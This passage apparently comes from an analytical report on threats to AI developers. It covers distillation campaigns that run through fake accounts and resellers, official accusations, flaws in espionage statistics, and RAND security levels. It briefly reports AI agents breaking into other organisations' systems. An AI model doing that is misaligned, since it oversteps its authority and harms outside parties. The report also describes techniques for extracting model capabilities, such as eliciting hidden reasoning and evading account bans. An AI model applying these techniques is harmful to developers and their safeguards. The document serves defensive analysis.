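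Outsiders cannot download or query a powerful model that its developer has not released, and engineers hired away from the company would need months and a great many chips to rebuild it. If such a model could find zero-days faster than a state's own specialists, an intelligence service would have good reason to use some of the zero-days it already holds to steal the model.

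## Rival companies that copy a model through its public interface

A rival company can learn from a released model by asking it questions. This suits a rival better than breaking in, because a company with customers and investors has a lot to lose if a court finds that it stole files. Unlike most criminals, a rival also has the chips, data and engineers to turn what it learns into its own model. Rivals can also get secrets by hiring people who bring them along or with help from a state's spies. But in 2026 American developers and officials complained repeatedly about unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission.

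### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software. It collects 50,000 faulty programs, each with a test that a correct repair will pass. It sends the programs to a leading model and asks for a repair of each one, with a step-by-step explanation. It runs the tests and throws away the answers that fail, along with any duplicates. Then it trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the same answers. With enough varied examples, the model also gets better at repairing programs it has never seen.

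A rival can also use the leading model to write new problems, clean training data or grade answers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against such copying. In grading, the rival's model attempts a problem many times, the leading model scores each attempt, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. This helps with work that has no simple test, such as rewriting a large program in another language without losing features. It also lets the rival's model learn from its own attempts, so in principle it could surpass the leading model at some tasks.

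The copy picks up some of the original's skills, and often its style, in the areas the questions covered. It doesn't have the original's weights, and the two models may have quite different architectures. RAND's list of attacks includes reconstructing weights from a model's answers, but that is a different and much harder task.

Many developers hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still teach another model to work through problems step by step.

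### How the questions get through

Network security doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the rival never breaks in. Even if a developer kept its weights behind RAND's strongest defences, the rival would still get the model's answers, because the developer sells them. Individual questions don't look suspicious. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any honest customer might do. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

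Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so companies there go through resellers, which American officials call "transfer stations". The resellers open large numbers of accounts with false details and replace the ones Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. CNAS found resellers on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, including one with more than 50,000 sales of Claude access. Another reseller lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses. Most of the resellers' customers presumably just want to use a good model, which makes the distillers among them harder to detect.

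Requests can also reach a model through cloud providers and through services that route each question to one of several models. Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the companies that made the models. This protects honest customers' secrets, but it also means the developer may never see suspicious prompts. If a rival splits its requests between several routes, each provider sees only part of the campaign.

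### The accusations and the replies

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to The News International. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

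Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases other providers' observations. The data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

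Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI, but it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Google also documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at a model's reasoning, according to CNAS, but did not say who was behind it.

On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memorandum that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as well as jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

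On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the most detailed government accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory named the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and listed the models and skills each company had targeted. MiniMax, for example, had tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product, according to SecureWorld's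 *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

SecureWorld reports that the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and that the targets included GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after DeepSeek first released both models, so it could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction.

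None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral method used by developers worldwide and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models (The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) has a translation). The ministry also accused American companies of putting unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements, according to the state newspaper Global Times. These arguments are a stronger defense of distillation itself than of using false accounts to do it.

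Large-scale unauthorised distillation very probably took place, although the accusers all have commercial or political reasons to make the problem look large. OpenAI, Anthropic and the agencies describe similar methods, and anyone can see the resellers' advertisements. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who said Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". The case against each company is harder to judge, because it depends mostly on records that only the accusers hold.

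### How much a rival gains

No independent estimate shows how much the accused companies gained. Researchers could measure the gain by training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The research group Epoch AI has made limited measurements on publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific tests. Its results confirm that distillation works, but don't show how much of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's progress came from it.

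Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to distil, but it's equally plausible that Chinese developers put their limited resources into it because customers pay for it.

CNAS gives more weight to the volume of data. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. A third would be only about 8 to 21 times as much, and the three companies did not take equal shares. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. The volume argument is much stronger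 for MiniMax, whose share would be at least 120 billion tokens.

CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not use distillation unless it benefited them. That is reasonable, but distillation is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the gain is small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The White House conceded in its memorandum that copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

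A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic considers this likely, which is plausible because a rival that collects answers about programming will see few refusals to help with weapons. But the rival can separately train its model to refuse such requests, so the danger depends on whether it does.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

| Defence | How it hinders copying | Cost to honest customers |
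|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make false accounts harder to open | Delay, paperwork and less privacy |
| Limits on use | Reduce how many answers each account can collect | Heavy users have to stop or pay more |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Links accounts with similar prompts, timing or payment details | More monitoring, and false alarms about colleagues who work alike |
| Hidden reasoning | Withholds valuable training material | Harder to check how the model reached an answer |
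| Deliberately weaker answers | Spoil the data that a rival collects | Customers under false suspicion get worse service |

Limits on individual accounts are weak against a company with thousands of accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without breaking any rule. Looking for links between accounts works better, because even a reseller that hides its customers' identities has to pass their questions to the model.

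Identity checks make resellers' accounts more expensive to replace. Anthropic tightened the checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. But students and small companies are also among the customers who most need easy access. As Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee, AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of access.

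The warning signs can also point to legitimate customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies' list includes uninterrupted use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A business that answers customers' emails automatically could show both signs on the first day of its subscription.

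The agencies' most contentious advice is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning or switching them to a less capable model. The secrecy is meant to stop distillers from changing accounts. But if a detection system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of two million honest accounts, 2,000 customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. SecureWorld adds that other heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

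Companies that copy a model by training on its answers may notice sooner than ordinary customers when the developer secretly weakens those answers, since NSA, CISA and FBI say these companies already test answer quality to detect countermeasures. It would be fairer to ask a suspected customer for proof of identity first, and to weaken answers in secret only when the evidence is strong.

Developers can also pool their evidence, since each sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud providers. CNAS argues that uncertainty about American competition and privacy law slows this exchange, and suggests sharing digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. That would protect customers' privacy, but a distiller could defeat exact fingerprints by changing a few words, so the system would also have to recognise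 similar prompts.

### Whether it counts as espionage

Distillation is a legitimate method and doesn't require breaking into a network, although the Washington Examiner called it "espionage" in its headline and wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks. Developers distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones, OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models, and both the White House and the agencies accept that distillation has proper uses. A company that pays for answers and trains on them against the provider's terms may only have broken a contract.

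The accusers have also built their models on other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. This makes the company's complaint about unfair copying less persuasive, though it doesn't entitle a rival to break Anthropic's terms. China's charge of a double standard is weaker where the Chinese models are open-weight and their developers allow distillation, because nobody needs a false account to use them.

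CNAS argues that companies that use fraudulent credentials to copy a model may be committing wire fraud under American law, as well as breaching a contract, and may be violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. This argument applies to how the companies got access and would not make distillation itself a crime. In April 2026 a House committee approved a more direct response, a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

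American officials also worry about export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls by giving Chinese companies capabilities they would otherwise need more chips to develop. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls are still worth having. Both points can be true, but together they allow almost any outcome to count in favour of controls, since slow Chinese progress would suggest that the controls work and fast progress could be attributed to distillation. Anthropic also stands to gain if its rivals have fewer chips.

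"Espionage" is a reasonable description of the false identities and hidden routes, but planning defenses around that term could lead developers to guard the weights more closely, which would not stop the requests. The staff who deal with fake accounts and payment fraud should do most of the practical work, because they already look for many of the same signs.

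## Judging whether espionage against AI developers is increasing

The complaints about distillation are part of a broader claim that espionage against AI developers is increasing. A planner who accepts that claim may have to pay for stronger defences sooner. The claim combines five things that can change separately. Attackers may have more reason to steal, be more capable, try more often or succeed more often. Defenders may also detect and report more of the attacks, which would raise the number of known cases even if attackers had changed nothing.

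### Who makes the claim

American lawmakers were worried about AI theft well before the distillation disputes of 2026. In April 2025 a House committee published an investigation that accused DeepSeek staff of infiltrating American models, and by May another committee was studying how to stop the theft of model weights (The Washington Times, 2025). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the claims about DeepSeek "groundless". Developers made their own accusations in February 2026, when OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" (quoted in Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

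Most of these statements are about whether China steals, not whether it steals more than before. At the end of April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) referred to "mounting evidence", but evidence can accumulate even if the amount of espionage stays the same.

Two later statements do claim an increase. CrowdStrike (2026), an American cybersecurity company, announced on 9 June that groups linked to China "are escalating espionage against technology organizations" to steal AI capabilities. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that China "has intensified its efforts" to catch up with American developers through distillation, theft of intellectual property and "other illicit means". The committee's statement would be true even if only distillation had increased. A developer deciding whether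 to spend more on guarding its weights needs separate information about break-ins.

### Motive and capability

Thieves have more to gain than they did a few years ago because models cost more to train. Estimates for the largest training runs of 2024 go up to about five times what the computing for GPT-4 cost. These figures may not cover the same expenses, but the increase is clear enough. Export controls add to the motive. Chinese industry leaders have blamed a shortage of advanced chips for stalled progress, according to *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief by the Washington think tank FDD. Such a shortage makes it more tempting to steal a finished model or any design that gets more out of each chip.

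It is much harder to know what a foreign intelligence service has been told to collect. In CrowdStrike's press release, Adam Meyers, one of its executives, calls AI capabilities "the prize adversaries are after". In a blog post about the same research, CrowdStrike more cautiously called them "likely a high-value target", because China wants to be self-sufficient in important technologies. That is a reasonable inference, but it isn't an observation of what the intruders took.

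Chinese developers can also build more themselves. In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies use them. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Both findings support the sceptic's point that a state with easier options has less need to break in.

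The evidence on capability is more direct. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that attackers used 42% more zero-days before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) reports that, when somebody had published a working demonstration of a flaw, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours. Two groups linked to China attacked within a day of the disclosure of a serious flaw in a web application.

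Criminals now also move faster once inside a network. The average time they took to get from the first computer to another fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. This is weak evidence about intelligence services, since a spy may be willing to wait months to avoid an alarm.

CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI. This figure is hard to interpret because the count may rise whenever a busy group starts using a chatbot, even if the group attacks no more than before. CrowdStrike also reports that most groups that adopted AI attacked more than in 2024. That is better evidence, though groups that were already expanding may have been the quickest to try new tools. The tests and real attacks in which AI agents did much of a skilled hacker's work are a stronger reason to expect more capable attackers.

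### What CrowdStrike counted

CrowdStrike published three reports in 2026 with figures that people could cite as evidence of more attempts. The figures cover overlapping periods but measure different things.

| Report | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Threat Report* | 2025 | Intrusions by China-linked groups in all sectors | Up 38% on 2024 |
| *Technology Threat Landscape Report* | April 2025 to March 2026 | State-backed targeted intrusions at technology companies | China-linked groups behind 58.5% |
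| *Threat Hunting Report* | July 2025 to June 2026 | Intrusions by all attackers at technology companies | Up 5% on the previous twelve months |

Neither the 38% nor the 5% measures espionage against AI developers, although someone could quote the first to show a surge or the second to play it down. The 38% covers every sector, and the increases CrowdStrike highlights in its introduction are in logistics (85%), telecommunications (30%) and financial services (20%). Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* repeated several of these figures, but took them from CrowdStrike, so they still have only one source.

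The technology report is closer to the subject, but its definition of the sector covers hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, according to TechInformed, with no separate category for AI developers. CrowdStrike also did not name the companies attacked, as Insurance Journal (2026) noted. The modest 5% therefore does not prove that AI developers have been left alone, because a large change in attacks on them could barely change the total. If ten of every 1,000 attacks on technology companies hit an AI developer, and that number tripled to thirty, the total would rise by only 2%.

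The 58.5% is China's share of the cases, and CrowdStrike's press release gives no earlier share or number of cases to compare it with. China's share could have grown because other countries' hackers became less active. The total may also be small. North Korean groups accounted for 22% of the cases, Iranian groups for 14.6% and Russian groups for 4.9%. The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 41, with 24 cases for China, 9 for North Korea, 6 for Iran and 2 for Russia. The real total could be a multiple of that, but if it is 41, attributing four of China's cases to another country would lower its share by almost ten percentage points.

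CrowdStrike also excluded one North Korean operation from these shares because it was large enough to skew them. Its members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, mainly for the salaries. The operation accounted for 47% of the sector's state-backed "hands-on" intrusions, in which a person controls the attack directly. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on intrusions. If all these figures have the same base, which is uncertain, China-linked groups were behind at most about 11% of the hands-on intrusions at technology companies (0.35 × 0.53 × 0.585). Both 58.5% and 11% could be correct because they are shares of different totals, but they would give readers very different impressions.

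Attackers may break into a technology company for reasons other than stealing its technology. For example, they may want a software company mainly for its access to customers. CrowdStrike gave three examples of Chinese activity in its blog post and did not mention stolen AI in any of them. One group targeted email systems in Asia that might give access to government messages. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in several sectors. The third exploited flaws in North American technology companies' systems and kept its access.

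Some figures about attacks on AI cover companies that use AI rather than develop it. In February CrowdStrike reported that attackers had injected malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, but this isn't evidence that spies are trying to steal models.

### How a count can mislead

The number of reported attacks depends on how many occur, what share of them victims detect, and what share of those they report. Suppose there are 100 attacks in each of two years, and victims report every attack they detect. If they detect 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, reported attacks double from 10 to 20, even though the actual number of attacks stayed the same.

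Espionage can also increase without a rise in reported cases. If attempts double from 100 to 200 while the detection rate falls from 20% to 10%, the number of reported cases stays at 20.

A security vendor can also see more attacks as it wins customers. If a vendor gained 15% more customers and detected 20% more of the attacks on each one, it would report a 38% rise even if attackers' behaviour had not changed (1.15 × 1.20 = 1.38). These two percentages are invented to match the published figure, but CrowdStrike did extend its threat-hunting service in 2025 to data from other companies' security products, and it began using AI agents to help its analysts. Both changes should help it find attacks it would once have missed.

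Attackers have also become harder to detect. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020, because intruders increasingly use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools. So it is unclear whether CrowdStrike now catches a larger share of attacks than it did five years ago.

Definitions also change. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting reports used to cover only hands-on intrusions, but the 2026 edition also includes automated attacks. Even so, total intrusions rose by only about 4%, compared with 27% in the previous edition. If CrowdStrike counted the earlier year by the old definition, the wider scope would have added to the total, and hands-on intrusions may have fallen.

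A percentage without a base can also make a small change look large. State-linked intrusions by groups skilled at attacking cloud services rose by 266% in 2025, which matters to AI developers because many rent cloud computers. That could mean an increase from 50 cases to 183 or from 500 to 1,830, and a planner would react differently to each.

### Prosecutions and disclosures

Courts test the evidence, but there are too few cases to show a trend. FDD described Linwei Ding's conviction in January 2026 as the first for economic espionage related to AI. The yearly total of such convictions would therefore have risen from zero to one, then returned to zero in August, when the judge threw out the espionage counts.

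Ding copied most of the files in 2022 and 2023, so his case would also appear in the wrong year. Prosecutors' priorities affect the count too. The Justice Department ended its programme against Chinese economic espionage in 2022, and FDD now wants it to focus more on these cases. If prosecutors follow that advice, convictions could rise even if spying doesn't. The count could also stay low while spying increases, because it is hard to prove that a thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

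Developers have become more open about at least some intrusions. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public, but it published accounts of the theft of customer records from Mixpanel in 2025 and of the TanStack worm in 2026. It may be suffering more intrusions or disclosing more of them. The cases also differ, since the 2023 breach involved no customer data and a company has less choice about telling customers when their data is stolen.

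The public still depends almost entirely on companies to disclose security incidents. In the summer of 2026, several developers revealed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web pointed out that the companies had disclosed every incident themselves and that no regulator had caught any. Although these were not thefts from AI developers, a regulator that missed them would probably also miss a quiet theft of model weights.

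### Known thefts, and how much silence proves

Few thefts of model weights are known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft. The two accounts may differ because some people would count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as thefts. Either way, known thefts are far too few to show whether successful thefts are becoming more common.

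Thieves have taken other assets more often, including Google's chip designs, messages about OpenAI's research and Mistral's source code. But the culprits appear to have been criminals, a lone hacker and an employee with his own start-up, so these cases don't show that foreign intelligence services are stealing more secrets from AI developers.

Such services may have succeeded without being detected. Crypto AG's secret lasted for decades, and even Ding, an amateur, went unnoticed for more than 19 months.

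The lack of any public report is weak evidence that a particular theft didn't happen. Suppose a theft of weights has a 20% chance of becoming public within two years, and a planner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one happened two years ago. Hearing nothing since then was certain if there was no theft and 80% likely if there was one, so the planner should lower the estimate from 50% to about 44%.

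The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many thefts than against one or two. If ten thefts had taken place, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would still be secret is about 11%. Some insiders believe that states regularly steal weights, but the public record fits that less well than it fits one or two undiscovered thefts. However, the ten cases might not be independent, because an intelligence service that knows how to hide one theft from a developer can probably hide the next in the same way.

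### What the speakers stand to gain

CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it counts, and its blog post on the technology report ends by inviting readers to try its product. Its figures may still be accurate, since few others have as much data and customers would eventually notice invented threats, but its commercial interest affects how it explains them. When total intrusions rose by only 4%, it wrote that the plateau "does not indicate a drop in adversary intent" and attributed it to attackers who plan more complex campaigns. This may be right. But if the company interprets a large rise as a growing danger and a small one as a more mature danger, it is unlikely to interpret any figure as good news.

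The 4% figure is more credible than the explanation, because a security vendor would presumably have preferred to publish a bigger number.

Developers may want government help with security, or limits on foreign competitors. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observed that big American developers are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. But the American developers' interests are not identical. OpenAI signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*.

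Developers also have more reason to publicise some losses than others. A company that complains of distillation presents itself as the victim of customers who broke the rules and implies that its model is worth copying. Admitting a break-in reveals a failure of the company's own security, which may frighten customers and investors or lead to lawsuits, and it may also show the thief how much the company knows. This could be one reason why Anthropic and OpenAI have written at length about distillation while so little is public about attempts to steal their weights.

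Agencies and lawmakers often describe a threat to justify new powers, money or rules. The House committee's November report, for instance, recommends penalties for extracting capabilities from American models and support for an American alternative to Chinese ones. Its warnings may still be well founded, but part of the evidence is in a classified annex. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the findings draw on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. A reader can easily mistake one source for three when lawmakers repeat an agency's assessment and a newspaper repeats the lawmakers.

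China's government has an obvious interest too. Insurance Journal reported that its embassy dismissed CrowdStrike's technology report as "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Beijing routinely denies such accusations, so a planner can learn almost nothing from the denial about whether this one is true.

### How strong the evidence is

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Strength |
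|---|---|---|
| More motive | Higher training costs, scarce chips and China's stated ambitions | Fairly strong, but indirect |
| More capable attackers | Faster use of published flaws, more zero-days in use, AI tools | Strong for criminals, moderate for states |
| More attempts | Developers' accounts of distillation; vendors' counts for whole sectors | Moderate for distillation, weak for break-ins |
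| More successes | A few known cases over several years | Very weak |
| More detection and reporting | Wider monitoring by vendors, more disclosures by developers, more official inquiries | Strong for reporting, moderate for detection |

The evidence on distillation attempts is better than the evidence for the other items in the same table row because several developers and agencies have described similar campaigns, but none of them gives year-by-year totals.

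A planner can reasonably tell a board that attackers now have more reason to target AI developers and better tools to do it. It would go too far to add that foreign intelligence services are breaking into AI developers more often each year. Since a threat can be serious without growing, the budget doesn't have to depend on that claim.

### Data that would settle it

Members of Congress have started to ask for some of the missing facts. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their weights. He also asked how they defend against such theft. Khanna argued that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a theft by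 a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Alper reported that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

These questions are better for judging a trend than the ones Grassley and Banks sent in April. Summaries from the Senate Judiciary Committee and Banks's office suggest that the senators asked mostly about defences, staff and whether companies notify the government. One question quoted in Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) was about change over time, but it concerned the number of Chinese nationals with privileged access to weights or related assets. The answer would describe a company's hiring but would not show whether any of those people had done something wrong.

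Even full answers to Khanna would be hard to add up. One company might count every suspicious email as an attempt and report 10,000, while another might count only intruders who reached a server with weights on it and report two. The companies would need to use the same definition and give separate figures for each year. Outsiders will learn from the exchange only if the companies or Khanna publish the totals.

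Developers could produce more reliable figures by reporting incidents confidentially to a body that publishes only totals. Each report would state when the intrusion happened, when and by whom it was discovered, which asset the intruders wanted, how far they got and how confident the investigators are about who they were. The body would count each case in the year it happened and revise older totals as new cases came to light. It would also publish a separate series for companies that had reported every year, so that growth in membership wasn't mistaken for an increase in attacks. Because there are so few leading developers, a total of one could identify the victim, so the body might have to publish ranges or include cloud providers and suppliers in the figures.

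Two independent lists would allow a rough estimate of how many cases nobody reported. Suppose developers find 30 intrusions in a year, intelligence agencies find 20, and ten appear on both lists. The developers found half of the agencies' cases, so they may have found about half of all cases, which suggests a total of 60. If the estimate for the following year were also 60 but the developers' own count rose to 40, the rise would more likely reflect better detection than more espionage. The method works only if the lists are independent, so a case that a developer found through an agency's warning should count only for the agency. It would also miss most operations that are too well hidden for either side to find, which are the kind the most capable states are likely to run.

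## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Outsiders don't know how often states try to steal from AI developers, but a planner still has to decide which attackers the defences should stop. RAND's five security levels set out the choices.

| Level | What the protected system should do | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | OC1 |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals | OC2 |
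| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders | OC3 |
| SL4 | Likely stop most routine operations by leading state agencies | OC4 |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5 |

A claim to have reached SL5 is weaker than a claim to have reached the other levels, partly because nobody can test it properly. A developer that aims for SL2 or SL3 can hire professionals to attack it and see how far they get. The same test for SL5 would need 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. No security firm can supply them, so the developer has to support its claim mostly with argument.

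"Likely" and "most" also leave room for failure. Suppose a developer's SL4 defences stop 90% of routine state operations. If states launch three independent operations in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%.

Choosing a security level means accepting most of the risk from attackers stronger than that level is meant to stop. A board that approves SL3 should know that the company will have only weak protection against a state that targets it.

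### From an asset to a level

A planner can start by asking what would change if somebody stole the asset, because some thefts would change very little. RAND, for example, sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. An unpublished model weaker than the best open-weight ones also needs less protection, because a thief could download a better one.

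The planner then asks who would gain enough from the theft to attempt it, and what harm they could do. The most dangerous thief is not always the one with the most resources. Suppose a model can help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A state with its own weapons programme may gain little from it, so the main danger is that somebody publishes the weights or sells them to people who could not otherwise make one. A model that can automate AI research would be more useful to a state or a rival with enough chips to exploit it. The developer could reasonably choose SL3 for the first model and SL4 or SL5 for the second.

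Stronger defences can take years to build, so a developer has to choose which attackers to defend against based on the models it expects to have by then. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of its safety goals, which it last updated in October 2026. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive. If they arrive in early 2027, however, part of the security programme may not be ready.

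### Different levels for weights and insights

A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

Another reason for such a split is that strongly protecting insights disrupts research more than strongly protecting weights does. The disruption may not be worthwhile for a technique that competitors will probably discover within months.

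The opposite combination makes little sense, because stolen weights can give away some of the insights too.

A developer doesn't have to protect every insight at the same level. It could put one exceptional training method in a small, isolated project at level 4 and leave the rest at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, since their framework covers only what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker.

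### What developers have promised

Leading American developers publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, Google DeepMind its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, Meta its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 and xAI its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so the table may not match later versions.

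| Developer and date | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded | What triggers stronger security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Most attackers", according to its roadmap | Existing protections leave out states that target the company and some insiders | Greater ability to help make weapons or automate research; SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No list | No list | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement; at "critical", development stops until OpenAI has defined adequate controls |
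| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those covered by the recommended RAND level | Those above that level | SL2 for dangerous weapons or hacking capabilities; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers in general | No list | "High" risk limits access to a core team; "critical" risk stops development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers other than states | States, by implication | No higher level |

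Outsiders can judge such a promise by asking whether a particular theft would break it. If a criminal group stole xAI's weights, the company would have missed its own standard, but a theft by a state would not prove that. OpenAI's text doesn't allow this test because it lists security practices without specifying which attackers they must stop. Meta promises to protect models with critical risk only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

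Google's levels are clearer, but its choice of SL2 for models that could help with weapons is surprisingly low. RAND puts crime syndicates and well-resourced terrorist groups at OC3, so a company that only just meets SL2 has little reason to expect to stop them. Google may have reserved the higher levels for research models because states would want those most, but that doesn't explain why a model that could help terrorists should have protection they can overcome.

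### How Anthropic's exclusions changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set a goal for its third level of protection, ASL-3. Attackers other than states should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and its numbers do not match RAND's.)

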